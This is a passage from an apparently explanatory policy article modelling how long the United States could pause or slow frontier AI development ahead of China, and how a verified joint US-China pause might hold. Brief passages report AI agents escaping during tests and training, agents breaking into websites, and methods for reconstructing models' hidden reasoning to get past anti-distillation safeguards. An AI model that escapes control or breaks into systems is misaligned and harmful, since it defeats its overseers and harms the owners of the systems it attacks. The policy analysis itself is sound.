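A six-month lead therefore pays for a 12-month halt. The same formula shows how long a seven-month lead would last for followers that depend on the leader to different degrees:

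| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | How long a halted leader with a seven-month lead stays ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 50% | 10 months |
| 80% | 14 months |
| 90% | 18 months |

Amodei's rule is correct only in the first row. But Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which had estimated them by judgement, and calculated how much copying would make both figures true. In his full model, where research accelerates, copying would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Because he assumed the catch-up time and did not measure how much China depends on the United States, his model isn't evidence that a six-month lead would last a year.

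The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation is worth a fourfold increase in chips. In Gan's model, four times as much computing power for research doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. Distillation would then supply about half of China's progress, and a seven-month lead would last ten months. Other kinds of drafting would lengthen that somewhat. Combining the two models gives only a rough check, but it suggests that the United States could stop for perhaps ten to 14 months, which is longer than Amodei allows but far short of the years that Lifland thinks safety work needs.

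### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In the example, the follower's own research adds 0.2 points a month, a fifth of the leader's full speed, so the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least that fast. If the leader advances at 0.4 points a month, the gap shrinks from six points and levels off at about 1.5.

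However, a smaller lead leaves less time to deal with an emergency. The leader could halt for 12 months with a six-point lead, but for only about five months with a 1.5-point lead. A country might slow down for years without losing first place, then find a serious fault in its newest system when its lead had become too small to let it stop and fix the problem.

The full model gives a more extreme result. A racing leader spends half its computing power on capability research. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, because the follower has far less capacity. Halving the speed of research means using a quarter of the computing power, so the leader can match the follower's own research with only

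50% × 0.131² ≈ 0.86%

of its computing power. At just under this share, the leader's takeoff takes 47 months instead of 18, and the follower draws level just as the leader finishes. If the leader cuts its research share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to steer that close to the limit, but the general point is useful: a leader can give up most of its speed and still be hard to overtake, as long as the follower depends on it.

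Slowing down can also backfire even if the leader stays ahead. Gan tests several domestic rules while the follower keeps racing. Two of them, a ceiling on monthly risk and a required lag before the newest models can help with research, make the leader's own systems safer but increase the danger to the world. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and has very capable systems of its own. In this scenario, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Slowing down early in the takeoff therefore carries less of this risk than slowing down at the end, although most people would be most inclined to stop at the end.

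### Limiting what American companies can use

In December 2026, ChinaTalk applied the same reasoning to policy, considering two scenarios to assess whether Chinese laboratories would slow down if the United States did so alone. In one, the government limits what companies may use, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expected the United States to lose a good part of its lead in this scenario, but probably not all of it.

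The reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up half its chips doesn't lose half its progress. At IFP's rate, each halving costs about 3.25 months, so this is what would happen to a lead of 6.5 months:

| Share of computing power that American companies give up | Months lost | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 6 months |
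| 25% | 1.3 | 5.2 months |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.25 months |
| 75% | 6.5 | None |

This calculation keeps China's benefit from distillation fixed at 6.5 months. In practice, Chinese companies would have less to learn as the gap narrowed, so the United States would probably lose less than the table shows. Even so, it could not safely count on keeping its lead after giving up three-quarters of its computing power.

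The effect of limits on automated research on the lead is harder to estimate. If AI research began to sustain its own acceleration, a country that refused to automate would fall further behind every month, and a follower that automated freely would soon no longer need to copy the leader. China's smaller supply of chips for running automated researchers would delay this but not rule it out. A ban on automation is therefore much riskier than a modest cap on chips, even though both count as pacing.

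### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. According to the article, this isn't really pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. The delay could even lengthen the American lead, since Chinese companies can't distil a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

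Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The true lead is nine months, and the gap between the releases is seven. Now suppose a new rule delays the American release by six months, to September. If the Chinese company depended entirely on the release, it would not match the model until the following April. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, so one of them should match the model on its own by February or March. The true lead would grow from nine months to as much as 13 or 14, while the gap between releases would shrink from seven months to five or six.

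The American company would lose some sales while it waited. ChinaTalk accepts this but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies. That doubt seems reasonable for customers who already have an older American model and would wait for the next one, but less so for those who choose mainly on price.

Keeping a model back for six months would deprive Chinese companies of little more if American companies managed to stop distillation in other ways. OpenAI says that testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time. But such defences may not last. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models improve greatly when trained on this reasoning. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

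Longer testing would also do little about some of the worst risks. It gives a company time to find out whether a model would help criminals and to warn the owners of vulnerable software. But OpenAI's agents escaped during tests and training in 2026, so a later release date would not have stopped them. A company that delays selling its best model may also use it in secret for longer to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about its progress.

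### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most actual safety laws require much less than either scenario. Companies must publish a safety plan, test for certain dangers and report serious incidents. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that such rules cost too little to make America lose the race.

His own exchange rate, in which a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, makes it possible to estimate the cost. If the rules took 1% of a company's computing power, the lead would shrink by

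log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.99) × 12 to 24 months ≈ 0.05 to 0.1 months

or about two to three days. Even rules that took 10% would cost only two to five weeks. Companies complain more about waiting than about computing power, but a wait before release mostly affects sales. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, the 90-day review that Trump refused to sign in May would have cost little of the true lead over China, and perhaps none.

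The leader would lose more of its lead if a rule stopped training until a company could prove that a model was safe, because nobody yet knows how to do that. Such a rule would amount to a pause, and its supporters should defend it as one.

### What would reverse these results

All the arguments for slowing down unilaterally rely on China's dependence on the United States. If Chinese laboratories became better at original research, a leader that stopped could hold them off for little longer than its current lead. ByteDance's founder has decided to stop using distillation, which could help Chinese laboratories improve at original research.

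Computing power matters just as much. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. Selling China large numbers of advanced chips would therefore leave less time for safety work, even if benchmark scores didn't change immediately. This is the best argument for Amodei's combination of chip controls and pacing, regardless of how Beijing feels about it.

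Spies could end the lead at once by stealing the leader's model, whereas a rival that copies the model's outputs catches up gradually. A company that paused without protecting its newest model might give a rival time to steal it and pull ahead.

Gan's estimates of risk depend on another assumption, that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to make the other's harmless. With that assumption, and with racing as dangerous as in his main scenario, these are the chances of a catastrophe anywhere:

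| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Only the leader halts, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both halt for 12 months | 27% |
| Both halt for 24 months | 7% |
| Both halt for 36 months | 2.3% |

For the first year, a pause by the leader alone is almost as good as a joint pause. After 12 months the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone, so any longer pause must be joint. But if each country stays dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the less careful follower still has to complete its takeoff. What the leader does about its rival's AI after winning may therefore matter more than the length of any pause, and that depends on who the leader is and how it would use its power.

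### Plan A

People who want a slowdown of several years need China to slow down too. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called in September for an international agreement banning any self-improving AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Besant proposes new mechanism for artificial intelligence between the US and China*. He also wanted safeguards to stop people from using AI to create biological or nuclear weapons.

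The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed proposal in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue to develop AI until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, then pause at that level until 2040. During the pause, each country declares how much computing power it has. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited facilities, and each country opens its research to the other.

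If governments stopped AI development at the level of top experts, they would already have AI that could help with medicine, science and safety research, so they would give up less than by stopping today. But both countries would be close to superintelligence when the pause began, and a government that cheated would need little further progress to reach it.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Under Gan's version of a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Their computing power still doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted its research would therefore have more chips to do it with each month, and would reach the leader's frozen position sooner:

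| When the follower starts to cheat | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

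Gan then asks when both governments would agree to such a pause and keep to it. He gives each of them these payoffs, before the cost of inspections:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both governments advance and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. If a cheater's rival finds out in time, it restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. If the rival finds out too late, the cheater gets 3.2. When q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

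1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32%. At the start of the pause, when the follower needs a year to catch up, inspectors can reach 32% even if they would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Each government gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys inspections that would find a violation in 18 months on average. They have the required 32% chance of finding one in time only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower needs less time than that, and the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than cooperation is worth to either country.

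If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors confirm it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If inspections cost half as much, it can last 31.8 months, but if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need considerably better terms than any one of these changes provides.

Plan A's openness may also undermine it, because a follower that can read all the leader's research will probably become more like the leader, and in Gan's model an agreement between similar countries is harder to keep. A follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9 months that the agreement needs from its first day. The American advantage in chips, which China resents, would make a joint pause easier to enforce.

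### How far to trust the clock

The dates are much too uncertain to justify their decimal places. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and his figure for the cost of inspections is also illustrative. He assumes, too, that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrank, the agreement could fail earlier.

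The result depends even more on what a cheater could gain. Gan treats catching up with the frozen leader as decisive, because a country might use a temporary advantage before either side went further. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and its growing computing power doesn't threaten the agreement in the same way.

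A treaty could also limit how many chips each country installs. Growth in computing power during a pause shortens the time the pause can safely last, so a verified cap on that growth would allow a longer pause. The cap would be expensive for countries that want to use existing AI throughout their economies, and it would hurt chipmakers.

Deterrence of this kind also leaves a large risk. A government that cheats despite the odds would succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of inspection. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much inspection, more than three times what the governments are willing to pay for. People who fear that a single breakout would be catastrophic should therefore want an agreement to do more than make cheating unprofitable on average.

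Roussel and colleagues' moratorium game is more hopeful than Gan's. Some governments in it will pause if they trust their rival to do the same, whereas each government in Gan's game would rather advance while the other waits. Bessent's statement that American laboratories must keep their lead and Trump's refusal to accept anything that might slow them down both seem closer to Gan's game. A serious accident could change this by making both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other. Until then, an agreement would probably have to rely on inspections.

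### What inspectors would have to find

Gan draws on an American assessment of START, the treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated collecting information, judging whether a violation matters militarily, and responding in time. AI makes the last two tasks unusually hard. A missile in the wrong place is clearly a violation, but a data centre that serves customers by day could train a forbidden model on the same chips at night.

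Inspectors would therefore need access to records of what the chips were doing as well as to the buildings. They would first have to find the chips. A government may be reluctant to declare smuggled chips, and an agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss the many that Chinese developers rent elsewhere and those in American companies' data centres abroad.

The main reason for optimism is that large training runs are easier to detect than small ones. A frontier model needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the buildings are visible in satellite images. But efficiency gains reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability, so a limit that covers every dangerous project in 2029 might miss some by 2035. A long-lasting treaty would need regular revisions, and each one would give both sides a chance to withdraw.

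Inspections can also threaten the security of the country that admits them, because an inspector who can confirm what a laboratory is training may learn how to train it. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare for this reason, but his own calculation counts only the money and effort that inspections take. If governments also fear for their secrets, they will accept less monitoring than his model allows.

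### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The existing dialogue between the two countries is far less ambitious. Trump and Xi first discussed consultations on AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September, before their summit in Washington, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Chip controls, the subject that divides the two governments most, were not on the agenda for these talks, according to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative.

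The White House and the Chinese State Council announced the dialogue in separate statements, which were nearly identical except that the Chinese one called it the China-US AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session during trade talks that month.

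*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He had earlier suggested that later rounds could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

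Both governments confirmed the next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither is known to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the session took place.

Much about the incident channel is also unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that ten days before the planned session, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the governments would then have to agree which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely case is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country, which OpenAI's agents have shown to be possible. Kyle Chan of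 Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such a channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, which might matter a great deal in a crisis. It wouldn't reveal a secret training run, because each government decides what to report. The Shenzhen understanding that humans should take part in military decisions has a similar weakness, because it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major.

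A more modest next step would be for the United States and China to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as Gilad Abiri proposes in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin. Shared testing requirements would barely weaken either side's position, and outsiders could check compliance with many of them by testing the finished model, without counting chips in a rival's data centres. The requirements would not slow training, but they could give officials in both countries some practice in checking each other's claims.

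The presidents will next meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the Americans are ahead and want to stay there, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
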